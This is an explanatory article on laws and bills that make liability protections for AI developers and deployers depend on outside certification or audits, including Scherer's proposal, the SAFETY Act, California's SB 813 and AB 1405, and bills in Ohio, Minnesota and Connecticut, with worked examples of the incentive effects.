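# Making Legal Protections for AI Services Conditional on Certified Model Behavior

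## How a legal protection can depend on a certificate

Some laws and legislative proposals give an AI service a legal advantage only if an outside body certifies how the system behaves. The advantage may be a defense in court, a limit on damages, or permission to offer the service to the public. The outside body, called the certifier, can be a government agency or a private auditor, and the certificate is its finding that the system met a stated standard. Lawyers call the rule a safe harbor when the advantage is relief from some or all liability. A safe harbor may protect the developer, which builds the model or application, or the deployer, which uses it or offers it to others.

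Some legal protections in other fields already depend on government approval. Since 2002, the United States has limited the liability of companies whose anti-terrorism products the Department of Homeland Security has approved. Federal approval of some medical devices can also block injured patients' lawsuits under state law, through what is called preemption. A detailed proposal for AI came in 2016, and state legislators have since taken up the idea.

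### What an AI company faces without a certificate

In the United States a company whose AI injures someone answers mainly to tort law, the largely state-made law under which injured people sue for money. An injured person can usually try one of two routes. In a negligence claim the plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the harm. In a product liability claim the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Liability there can be strict, meaning that the company pays even if it was careful. (The gap is narrower than it sounds. Many American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer one was available at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless.)

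The kind of claim an injured person can bring depends on how the law classifies AI. The lawyer Matthew Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), pointed out that AI may count as a product in one setting, where strict liability applies, and as a service in another, where negligence applies. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, courts must also decide when its experience with a user replaced its design as the legal cause of the harm. The Regulatory Review's *Encouraging Efficient Errors in AI Technologies* (2020) called the resulting mix "rough justice", because a plaintiff can generally show that the AI caused the injury but will struggle to tie the injury to a person behind the AI, and a negligence claim fails without that link.

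Sector rules apply in addition to tort law. A company whose software diagnoses disease may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, and one that operates driverless cars on public roads may need a state permit. These rules apply before anyone is hurt, and an agency can enforce them without waiting for a victim to sue.

A company without legal protection may owe a great deal for a harm that is easy to trace and nothing for a harm that no plaintiff can prove. Protection from lawsuits is therefore worth only as much to the company as those lawsuits would have cost it.

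### The forms a protection can take

Suppose a hospital offers patients a chatbot that sorts symptoms by urgency. The chatbot labels a patient's heart attack as indigestion. The patient suffers lasting damage and sues the developer, which holds a certificate for the chatbot.

If the developer has immunity, the patient has no claim against it, however careless it was. The court dismisses the case, ideally at the start.

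An affirmative defence can lead to the same result, but the developer must prove that it held a valid certificate and kept to the conditions. If it does, it wins even if the patient has shown negligence, injury and causation. If it cannot show, for example, that the hospital was running the certified version, the defence fails and the ordinary case continues. The patient may also see internal documents during the case, which an early dismissal would have prevented.

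Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took due care unless the patient overturns that assumption with evidence. The strength of this protection depends on what evidence the law accepts. The presumption is a small burden on the patient if any persuasive proof of carelessness can rebut it, but it is close to immunity if only proof of fraud can.

At the weak end, the certificate is evidence of care, and the jury decides how much weight to give it alongside the other evidence. Supporters of certification do not always distinguish this form from the stronger ones. According to MeriTalk, Andrew Freedman, an advocate of optional certification for AI, told an audience that a certificate would count in a negligence case as showing that "you met a standard of care". That could describe a piece of evidence, a presumption or a complete defence, and the patient's prospects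 are very different under each. The form is also negotiable, and successive versions of California's SB 813, a bill on certifying AI, reduced the certificate from a full defence to one piece of evidence.

A certificate can also be a condition of permission to operate. The company may not offer the chatbot to the public without it, but the patient may still be able to sue after the company is certified. For a company with one product, access to the market can be worth more than any protection from lawsuits, because losing that access closes the business.

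Legislatures can combine these forms. They can also cap damages, or change the liability rule so that a certified company is liable only for harm caused by its carelessness, while an uncertified one is liable for all the harm it causes.

### Five questions to put to any scheme

Two schemes can both promise protection for "certified AI" and have almost nothing else in common. Five questions bring out the differences.

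1. **What is certified?** It may be the system's behaviour, its documentation, or the company's procedures for managing risk. A behaviour test scores what the system does on a set of inputs or tasks. A review of a safety plan shows only what the company intends to do.
2. **Against what standard?** A certifier can measure an error rate against a fixed limit. It cannot do the same with "reasonable safety" until someone has decided what that means for the product in question.
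3. **Who certifies?** A government agency, a private firm under government licence and an auditor chosen by the developer have different skills and different reasons to say yes.
4. **What does the holder gain?** This is the form of protection, along with the claims and the defendants it covers.
5. **How is the protection lost?** It may expire, the certifier may withdraw it, or a court may find that the system that did the harm was not the system that the certifier approved.

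### Scherer's proposal of 2016

Scherer's imagined statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would set up a federal-style agency to certify AI systems as safe. The agency could not ban anything, so a company could still sell uncertified AI, but it would be strictly liable for any harm the AI caused. Its liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could collect the whole sum from any one company in the chain of development, distribution, sale or operation, and that company would have to recover the others' shares from them. If the agency had certified the system, the victim would have to prove actual negligence in its design, manufacture or operation.

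The agency would certify the system itself. Developers would run safety tests under the agency's rules and submit the results, the complete source code, and a description of every test environment. The agency would then run its own tests. Its governing board would publish the standards, and Scherer's examples cover the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals, and mechanisms for human control. The agency could limit a certificate to certain settings or make it conditional on certain safety procedures. New versions of a certified system would go through a shorter review, perhaps modeled on the one for generic drugs.

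Scherer thought the fifth question would almost certainly end up in court in many cases. A manufacturer might lose its protection, for instance, by selling to a distributor without a licence agreement that forbids modification. When the parties disputed whether the AI that caused the harm was still the certified AI, a judge would hold a pretrial hearing to find the point at which it had departed from the certified version. Companies responsible up to that point would keep their limited liability, and those responsible after it would face strict liability.

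Scherer argues for an agency because courts consider a technology one accident at a time, and only after harm. The jury studies the feature that failed and hears little about the people the product helped, and each side can find an expert to support nearly any claim. An agency can review a product's whole record before it goes on sale. Scherer also acknowledges that agencies have weaknesses. When a technology is young, the few people who understand it can earn more in industry, and experts on today's AI may misjudge tomorrow's. Rulemaking is also slow enough that a product may be obsolete before the rule meant for it takes effect.

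If the certifier may well be wrong, it helps that certification still allows negligence claims, so that a patient injured by a badly certified chatbot can sue. Scherer also proposed a public fund to pay successful plaintiffs when every company responsible was insolvent. The certifying agency would have to account publicly for its mistakes by publishing a report, like those on aircraft accidents, each time someone won a negligence suit over the design of a certified system.

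Scherer offered the scheme to start a conversation, and no legislature has enacted it. The certificate is attractive because the alternative is strict liability, which the statute would have to impose first. Where uncertified AI already faces only negligence claims, limiting certified AI to negligence claims would not reduce a company's liability.

### The SAFETY Act of 2002

The United States has run a similar scheme for anti-terrorism technology for more than twenty years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, makers of security equipment risked being ruined by claims from a single failure. Congress responded with the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002, or SAFETY Act, which lets the Department of Homeland Security approve products and services and limits what their sellers owe after an act of terrorism. The stated worry was that useful technology would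 otherwise stay off the market, so one criterion for approval is a substantial likelihood that nobody will deploy the technology without the protection. Other criteria include the technology's effectiveness and the danger to the public if it is absent.

The lower of the two tiers of protection is called Designation. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *FAQs*, a seller qualifies by showing that its technology was effective in operational tests or earlier use. The department then sets how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and the seller can owe no more than that amount for all claims from one attack. Plaintiffs cannot recover punitive damages and must sue in federal court. The department reads the statute as allowing injured people to sue only the seller, so customers are protected too. *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger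 and Dickinson, 2026) gives the example of an airport that uses an approved body scanner and therefore cannot be sued over the scanner's failure.

The upper tier is called Certification, and only designated technologies can have it. The department must find that the technology will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. The seller then gains a rebuttable presumption that it is protected by the government contractor defence, which shields firms from liability for designs the government approved. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in submitting information to the department. Because proof of a careless design does not rebut the presumption, the protection is almost as strong as immunity.

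Some of the evidence concerns how the technology behaves. For a detector, the department's *FAQs* describe figures such as the probability of detection and the false alarm rate in a realistic environment. The seller of a service can rely on past deployments or a documented, repeatable process. The department judges the material the seller submits without a formal hearing, and an applicant with a complete file can usually expect a decision within 120 days. A Designation normally lasts five years, but the seller can lose protection earlier by failing to certify that it has kept up its insurance, or by changing the technology significantly without telling the department.

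Companies were slow to use the scheme. The Department of Homeland Security (2006) counted six designated technologies in the first sixteen months, to February 2005, and 68 more approvals in the roughly fourteen months after it simplified the process. The total reached 240 by the end of 2008, according to FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009), and HSToday reported that it passed 1,000 about fifteen years into the programme. The department now plans for about 130 applications for Designation and 10 for Certification a year. Applying for Designation is cheap for a cap on liability after a terrorist attack. The department's *Supporting Statement for SAFETY Act* estimates that an application takes 80 hours of work, or $8,000 at the wage it assumes.

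The holders of this protection vary widely. Additions to the department's list of *Approved Technologies* in 2026 included the security programmes of Petco Park and Allegiant Stadium, an emergency notification system and several teams of explosive-detection dogs. In March 2025 the company Omnilert announced that its AI gun detection product had received full Designation, according to Security Systems News. At least one AI product therefore already has a limit on liability that depends on a government body's finding about how well it works.

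The thousandth approval, which HSToday's report treats as proof of success, shows that companies want the protection and that the department can process the applications. It does not show how many of these products would have stayed off the market without the Act, or how the protection would hold up in a trial. The one prominent attempt to use it came after a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas festival in October 2017. The hotel company MGM Resorts sued survivors, asking federal courts to declare that the Act protected it. MGM relied on its security contractor's certification and argued, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018), that the statute was broad enough to cover a mass shooting with no known motive. But the protection applies only to acts that the department determines to be terrorism, so a company with a valid certificate cannot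 know before an attack whether it will be protected. The department had made no such determination about the Las Vegas shooting. A specialist told the ABA Journal, for *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, that even a finding of terrorism would have covered only the contractor's services and not MGM's own. The dispute went to private mediation, and JD Supra's *A Shield From Cyber Liability*, written at that stage, noted that the Act remained untested in court.

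### What a shield does to the incentive to take care

Liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to prevent harm. A liability shield can take that reason away. Buiten (2022), writing about European law, observed that partly autonomous systems move control from users to producers. If so, often only the developer will be able to take the precaution that matters.

Suppose a developer could add a safety check to its product for $300,000. The check would reduce the chance of an accident that does $50 million of harm from 2% to 1%. This would prevent $500,000 of expected harm (1% of $50 million), so the check would benefit society by more than it costs. Whether the developer could expect to save money by adding it depends on how much of the harm the developer would have to pay for.

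| Rule | Expected liability without the check | Expected liability with the check | Saving from the check | Does the developer pay $300,000 for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Shield that blocks 60% of claims | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

If the shield blocks more than 40% of claims, the precaution saves the developer less than the $300,000 it costs, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it. Without the precaution, expected harm doubles from $500,000 to $1 million, and the victims bear more than 40% of it themselves.

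If the certificate requires the check, a developer with the 60% shield spends $300,000 on the check and expects to pay $200,000 in claims, for a total of $500,000. Without the certificate, its cheapest option is to do the check anyway and face full liability, for a total of $800,000. The developer will therefore seek the certificate. But in this example it would have done the check under full liability too, so the shield adds no safety and moves $300,000 of expected loss from the developer to the people it may injure. A conditional shield improves on ordinary liability only where ordinary liability works badly because victims cannot prove their cases, the company could never pay, or fear of ruin keeps a useful product off the market. The last of these problems was the argument for the SAFETY Act.

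A scheme can instead leave enough liability in place, as Scherer's does. The table assumes that an unshielded developer pays for every accident. Under a negligence rule that worked perfectly, a developer that added the check would owe nothing, because it had been careful, while one that skipped it would expect to pay the full $1 million. The check would then be worth its $300,000 cost with or without a certificate, and would remain so as long as victims of carelessness won at least 30% of the time. If The Regulatory Review is right about how hard it is to trace an AI's error to a person, victims may win less often than that, and a certificate that leaves only negligence claims standing may leave too little liability to make the check worthwhile.

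A shield must therefore either require the precaution or leave enough liability in place to make skipping it expensive. A cap on liability has the same problem. Suppose a designated seller under the SAFETY Act carried $20 million of required insurance and faced the same $50 million accident as the result of a terrorist attack. The check would save it 1% of $20 million, or $200,000, the same as under the 60% shield, so it would skip the check unless its insurer or the department insisted. Certification leaves the seller with almost no liability, so the precaution depends on how closely the department reads the seller's own data.

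## California's SB 813, from full defence to one piece of evidence

In March 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed a defence to nearly every injury claim involving certified AI. The final version, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, dropped that defence and treats an audit only as evidence.

### Private certifiers under public supervision

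The idea behind the bill appeared in 2019 in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They argued that government agencies lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI in detail. They proposed a market in which the government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators whose methods achieved them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, but they could not win clients by choosing easier targets, and a regulator that let its clients miss the government's targets would lose its licence.

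The policy analyst Dean Ball argued for a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer could choose to seek certification from a government-authorised private body. Certification would protect it from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. A voluntary scheme needs some such reward because companies otherwise have little reason to pay for scrutiny.

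SB 813 was voluntary too. Its sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, compared the proposed certifiers to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules. In letters reproduced on CalMatters' bill page, *SB 813* (2026), Fathom argued that private certifiers could update their standards as the technology changed, that companies would compete to earn certificates, and that California's scheme might become a national standard by default.

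Fathom also had an interest in the outcome. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, described Fathom as hoping to become a certifier. Fathom had estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify.

### The first version and its critics

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. McNerney replaced the whole text on 26 March, and the bill changed several more times before it became law.

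| Text | Who approves the certifiers | What the certifiers assess | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney General | Whether developers take "heightened care" and follow best practices | Affirmative defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | Attorney General | Care and best practices, with certificates for specific models and applications | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
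| 5 January 2026 | New state commission | The same, using risk limits and metrics that each certifier proposes | None |
| 2 July 2026 | State agency, using the commission's criteria | Whether a system substantially exceeds minimum legal requirements | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| 9 September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | The risks of a system or model | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

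The defence in the March text applied to any claim for personal injury or property damage if the AI was certified when the injury happened, and it was not limited to developers. In the earlier example of the hospital chatbot, the patient would have lost against both the hospital and the developer, even after proving that both were careless. Ball's proposal was narrower because it covered only harm from other people's misuse and withheld protection from grossly negligent developers.

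The California Senate Judiciary Committee called the defence "near total immunity" and gave two examples. In the first, a company buys certified software for its fleet of self-driving vehicles. It notices serious safety problems but puts the vehicles on public streets anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family cannot recover damages from the company or the developer, because neither intended the death. The most serious penalty the bill provides is that the certifier loses its state designation. In the second example, a certified application in a companion chatbot, a product designed to act as a friend or partner, encourages a user to commit suicide. A separate bill then before the Legislature would have let the family sue, but SB 813 would have blocked the claim.

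The committee concluded that a developer, once certified, would have little financial reason to look for new risks or to do more than the certificate required. It also concluded that a deployer would have a reason to avoid looking for risks at all, because knowledge of a danger might later help prove intent.

The point about developers is somewhat overstated. A certifier would have had to withdraw the certificate from a system that no longer met its requirements, and the developer would then have been liable for later injuries. But the certifier would have depended heavily on what the developer disclosed. The point about deployers is stronger, because the March text gave certifiers no power to supervise them. The fleet company would have had the full benefit of the certificate without owing the certifier anything.

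The committee also feared that certifiers would compete on leniency. Every certificate carried the same defence, however strict the certifier, so a company that wanted only the defence would choose the most lenient one. Fathom expected the opposite, a "race to the top" in which companies would seek certification to gain an advantage over competitors. That requires customers who can tell a strict certifier from a lax one and care about the difference. Certified companies would have received the defence even without such customers.

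The bill relied on the Attorney General to prevent a race to the bottom among certifiers, and the committee doubted that the office could do it. The bill did not explain how the Attorney General would monitor certifiers, beyond reading their annual reports and self-audits. Each certifier would write its own plan for reducing risk to an acceptable level. The Attorney General would judge the plan but could not modify it, and would have to approve at least one certifier. The bill set no threshold for certifiers' independence from the AI industry. A certifier could also tailor its plan to one part of the market, such as medical software, and still certify products in any other. Certifiers would largely have set their own targets, unlike the regulators in Clark and Hadfield's proposal, who compete to reach a target set by the government.

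The Attorney General could revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused "significant harm". That gave certifiers something to lose, but it would not have restored the claims of people already injured. A coalition of three advocacy groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, pointed out that the developer would stay protected even while its certifier was withdrawing the certificate. The groups preferred that the state regulate AI like other products that can do substantial harm.

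A group of academics and civil society experts defended the bill, replying that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies. They wrote that independent experts could set strong standards and would remain accountable to government. This is a reason to let private bodies write the standards, but it does not explain why a certificate should stop an injured person from suing. Supporters justified that protection with the argument in the bill's findings that legal safeguards would encourage developers to take more care and that less litigation would encourage investment.

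The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent plaintiffs, argued that the defence was unnecessary because a company can already tell a court that it followed industry standards, and the court can decide whether those standards were good enough. In their view, a company certified under sound standards would have a persuasive case without any new law, while the defence would also protect companies certified under poor ones.

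Industry groups also opposed the bill because of how the scheme would work, even though their members stood to gain from the defence. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers and asked what terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" meant. It also objected to excluding the industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to build on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

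### How the protection shrank

The committee approved the bill 10 to 0 on 29 April 2025, after McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. The new text, dated 1 May, also made clear that certificates applied to specific models and applications, not to companies. The Attorney General would have to write rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest.

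Replacing the defence with a presumption removed most of the certificate's legal value within five weeks of the first draft. The presumption protected only developers, so the certificate no longer protected the fleet company or the hospital. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and the evidence that a negligence claim needs anyway would usually have been enough. It would also have been little help against a strict liability claim.

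The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025, which stopped it for the rest of the year. The version that returned in January 2026 dropped the presumption and renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). An eight-member state commission would approve them instead of the Attorney General.

This version came closest to certifying behaviour in its requirements for IVOs. Applicants had to define an acceptable level of risk, propose measurable metrics with target levels, and explain how they would check that certified systems kept meeting them. An IVO could lose its designation if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind it was supposed to check for. But a developer that met an IVO's standards would have gained nothing in court. TechNet now complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

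The bill changed direction again in June. McNerney partnered with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors. SB 813 would now set up a seven-member commission to write two sets of voluntary standards. Ordinary auditors would check systems against minimum legal requirements, and IVOs would judge whether a system went substantially beyond them.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) gives a reason for setting up this audit system first. Legislators had put independent audit requirements into several AI bills over the previous two years, but California had never enacted one. Industry groups had objected that the state had no established rules on who could audit AI, to what standard, or with what accountability, and the committee concluded that this gap was the main obstacle. The committee's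 amendments also added the sentence, still in the law, that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could know enough to write standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the scheme would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. On 24 August McNerney removed the commission and both sets of standards from the bill, leaving the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, to decide who could be an IVO.

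Opposition had mostly faded by then. In January the Senate's analysis had listed nine opponents, including the Consumer Attorneys and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The analysis of 30 August listed only one, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association. The Assembly passed the final text that day by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed by 37 to 0.

### What the law requires

By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria for designating IVOs, its application requirements, and its procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. Under the enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), an applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once designated, an IVO must report each year on its methods and on changes in its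 funding that bear on its independence. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

The law also has no procedure for certifying an AI system. Earlier versions required certifiers to grant certificates, specify how long they lasted and withdraw them when a system fell short. The enacted version regulates the assessors and leaves the results of their assessments to them. Developers therefore have no formal status to lose, although an audit will presumably persuade a jury less if the system changed substantially before it did harm.

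The sentence about lawsuits is hard to apply because it covers an audit performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", and with the commission gone, nobody has a duty to write standards for AI systems. The agency must identify existing standards when it draws up its criteria for IVOs, and the working groups are to help identify standards, but the law leaves unclear which of these a company could use to support its case in court. The Business Software Alliance raised this objection before the final vote.

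Courts may also have to decide whether a behaviour test counts as an audit. The version of 24 August defined a covered AI audit as a check on whether a system met legal requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Two days later, the definition was changed to a check on the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, which is a review of how the company is run. Anthropic, which supported the final bill, distinguished these audits from the work of IVOs, which it expected to test advanced models directly. But the sentence about lawsuits refers only to "an audit" and does not require an IVO to conduct it.

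The rules on money also changed in those two days. Under the text of 24 August, an IVO could not have any financial, operational or management dependence on the company it assessed. The final version removed the word "financial". An IVO may accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement. An Assembly summary of the final text nevertheless described IVOs as "financially independent".

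The ban on payment by result prevents the crudest arrangement, a fee for a favourable report, but a disappointed client can still hire another evaluator the next year. Research on auditors in other industries suggests that this matters. The Assembly committee's July analysis quotes an Anthropic policy framework that recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any single developer, but the enacted law provides neither.

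### What AB 1405 adds

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have created an enrolment process for AI auditors and minimum standards for audits under state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the enacted law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to set up the auditor register. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct covered AI audits.

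Designation as an IVO therefore recognizes particular expertise, while auditors must register before they can do certain work. In that sense AB 1405 makes an auditor's legal permission conditional on meeting a state requirement, but neither law makes an AI company submit to an audit. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) treats the two laws as a single framework for assessing AI, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls that framework voluntary.

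### Who would still ask for an audit

The Judiciary Committee's main objection no longer applies. Under the enacted law, the pedestrian's family can sue both the developer and the fleet company, and an audit does not bar the claim, so companies keep whatever incentive ordinary liability gives them to be careful. The drawback is that SB 813 now lacks both of the methods that the proposals it grew out of would have used to bring companies to a certifier. Clark and Hadfield would have required companies to go, and Ball would have rewarded them with protection from lawsuits.

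An audit may still help as evidence that a developer took safety seriously, and the new law should spare the developer an argument over whether the audit is relevant. But the Consumer Attorneys said in 2025 that a company could already rely on its compliance with good standards, so the gain over the old law is small. Suppose a developer expects to pay $1 million in claims, as in the earlier safety-check example, and an audit costs $200,000. The audit pays for itself in court only if it reduces those claims by at least a fifth.

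It could also increase them. The law does not limit the use of audits to defendants or to favourable reports. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the developer releases the product anyway, the report may become the plaintiff's best evidence. A company that suspects it has problems might therefore prefer not to be audited.

The Business Software Alliance worried that companies would come to be expected to have voluntary audits. If audits become common, a plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have had one. SB 813 does not create liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, but that wording leaves room for a plaintiff to use the failure alongside other evidence. This pressure would grow as more companies had audits, so it can do little to persuade the first companies to get audited.

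Some companies may want an audit for commercial reasons. The Judiciary Committee suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive. The January 2026 version would have strengthened that incentive by having the commission recommend requirements for the state's own AI purchases, but the enacted law has no such provision. It also requires the agency to publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

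Laws that require audits may provide the best reason to hire an IVO or a registered auditor. Illinois enacted one in 2026 for large developers of the most advanced models. A draft federal bill would require such developers to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year, and in the summer of 2026 California legislators were considering annual audits for companion chatbots. Some of SB 813's supporters want to go further toward such requirements. Anthropic called the designation of IVOs a simple but important step and said that more work was needed to make developers adopt safeguards that independent experts evaluate. Xinhua reports that OpenAI, which supported both California laws, urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

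## Protection for verified risks in Ohio and for published documents in Illinois

California's final law gives an audited company little help in court. Bills in other states offered far more protection, but on different conditions. An Ohio bill would protect a company after a licensed certifier checks a named risk, but only when that risk leads to an injury. An Illinois bill would have required no outside check, and would have excused developers from liability for catastrophes if they published a safety plan and followed it before release.

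### Ohio's presumption for verified risks

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which Representative Ty Mathews introduced in December 2025, would have the state attorney general license IVOs, the kind of private certifier that also appears in California's SB 813. An applicant would have to name each risk it wanted to verify, propose an acceptable level for it, set measurable outcomes with baselines and targets, and provide a method for checking that verified systems kept meeting the targets. If the attorney general found the plan adequate for only some of the risks, the licence would cover only those.

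This comes close to certifying behaviour, although an IVO would also review paperwork such as the company's governance plans and staff training. The weak point is that under HB 628 each IVO would propose its own targets, and the attorney general would decide whether they were adequate. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by SB 813's sponsor Fathom, instead describes the IVO model as one where "government sets outcome-based safety standards". Two IVOs could hold licences for the same risk with different limits, so the Californian worry about companies choosing the most lenient certifier applies here too. An IVO could also change its targets by notifying the attorney general, who would have six months to reject the change.

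Verification would be voluntary. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note* identifies protection from lawsuits as a possible reason to seek it. In a suit over personal injury or property damage, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable if three conditions held:

- A licensed IVO had verified the system at the time of the injury.
- The injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and had verified for that system.
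- The system belonged to the market segment in the IVO's licence, if the licence named one.

The presumption is not limited to developers, so a hospital that deployed a verified chatbot could rely on it too. It is also broader than the one in California's May 2025 text, which presumed only that the developer had taken reasonable care. A presumption against liability should also apply to strict liability claims.

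To overcome it, the injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant committed at least one kind of misconduct on the bill's list and that the misconduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a sufficiently direct one. Clear and convincing evidence is a standard well above the "more likely than not" of most civil cases. The list includes recklessness, intentional wrongdoing, misleading the IVO, breaking a promise to it or a condition of the verification, hiding a new risk or a material change in risk, and failing to make a correction the IVO ordered.

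Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so a developer that overlooked an obvious precaution would keep its protection if it had been honest with the IVO and had done what the IVO required. The bill is still less generous than the upper tier of the SAFETY Act, which protects even a reckless seller if it was honest with the department. The self-driving fleet company in the California committee's example would probably lose its protection in Ohio because it was reckless.

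### Two users of a support chatbot

Suppose an IVO has verified an emotional support chatbot for only one risk, encouraging self-harm. The IVO's target allows one harmful reply per 10,000 conversations in which a user mentions suicide. The developer then updates the chatbot, finds in its own tests that the rate has risen to one in 500, and does not tell the IVO. A user in crisis receives a harmful reply and is badly injured.

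All three conditions hold, so the court starts by presuming that the developer is not liable. The user can point to the undisclosed change in risk if their lawyers can find out about it, but must then connect it to the injury. In 200,000 such conversations, the old version would have given 20 harmful replies and the new one gives 400, so about 95% of the harmful replies are due to the update, which is strong evidence that it caused the injury. If the rate had only doubled, the figure would be 50%, and the user would lose without other evidence.

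But the misconduct on the list is hiding the change, and the figures show only that the change itself caused the injury. The user must also show that the IVO, if told, would have had the update fixed or withdrawn in time. If the injury came two days after the update and the IVO normally takes a month to investigate, the developer has a good counterargument. The user may do better to argue that releasing the update after such test results was reckless, because that does not require guessing what the IVO would have done. Even a user who overcomes the presumption must still prove negligence or a defective product in the usual way.

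A second user asks the same chatbot about the dose of a painkiller, follows its wrong answer and suffers liver damage. The IVO never verified the chatbot for medical advice, so the presumption does not apply, and this user can sue as if there were no certificate. The developer therefore keeps its ordinary incentive to be careful about risks that nobody has verified. Some injuries will be harder to classify. If a user in crisis asks how much of a drug is safe and takes too much on the chatbot's advice, the case may depend on whether the injury arose from the risk of self-harm or from a dosing error.

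HB 628 is worst for people injured by a chatbot that performs exactly as verified. A service with 2 million such conversations a year could give 200 harmful replies and still meet its target. If the developer was honest and not reckless, users injured by those replies would have no misconduct to prove and would recover nothing, even if a cheap precaution could have protected them.

The bill may put too much pressure on the IVO in such a case. The attorney general must revoke an IVO's licence if a system it verified causes a material harm of the kind it was meant to prevent. Read literally, this rule could make the IVO lose its licence over one of the 200 replies that its approved target allowed. The presumption also depends on verification by a licensed IVO at the time of the injury, so the IVO's other clients might lose their protection against later claims through no fault of their own.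 The attorney general could avoid this by first giving the IVO a chance to fix the problem, which the bill permits when the public interest requires it.

HB 628 had three hearings in a House committee in March 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists Fathom, Gillian Hadfield and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce among the supporters who testified, and lists no opponents. As of September, the page showed no hearings after March. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it by the end of 2026.

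### Minnesota, Connecticut and Virginia

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), introduced in March, has the same three conditions but puts the state commissioner of commerce in charge of licensing. It also leaves out Ohio's list of misconduct and standard of proof. Without them, the presumption could be nearly useless to a company. Minnesota's general rule of evidence normally requires the other side only to produce some evidence against a presumption, and an injured plaintiff has to produce evidence of fault or a defect anyway. Plaintiffs would also have more records to use, because IVOs would have to keep their records of each verification, including later monitoring, for ten years. Ohio's ten-year rule covers only the documents behind an IVO's annual report.

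Connecticut has enacted a voluntary pilot. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) directs the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs, if it has the money to run the pilot. As in Ohio, applicants propose the acceptable level of each risk and how to measure it. A bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the effective date, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031.

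The pilot offers a small legal benefit, which Fathom promotes as "evidentiary support in the event of litigation". If a private party sues a verified company over personal injury or property damage, the company may show the jury its verification, as long as the case concerns a risk within the verification's approved scope. The act attaches no presumption to that evidence. As with California's law, the main benefit is less argument over whether the jury may hear about the verification. A company cannot use its verification against the attorney general or a state agency. IVOs may also verify protections against data privacy harms, but that verification gives a company no benefit in a privacy lawsuit.

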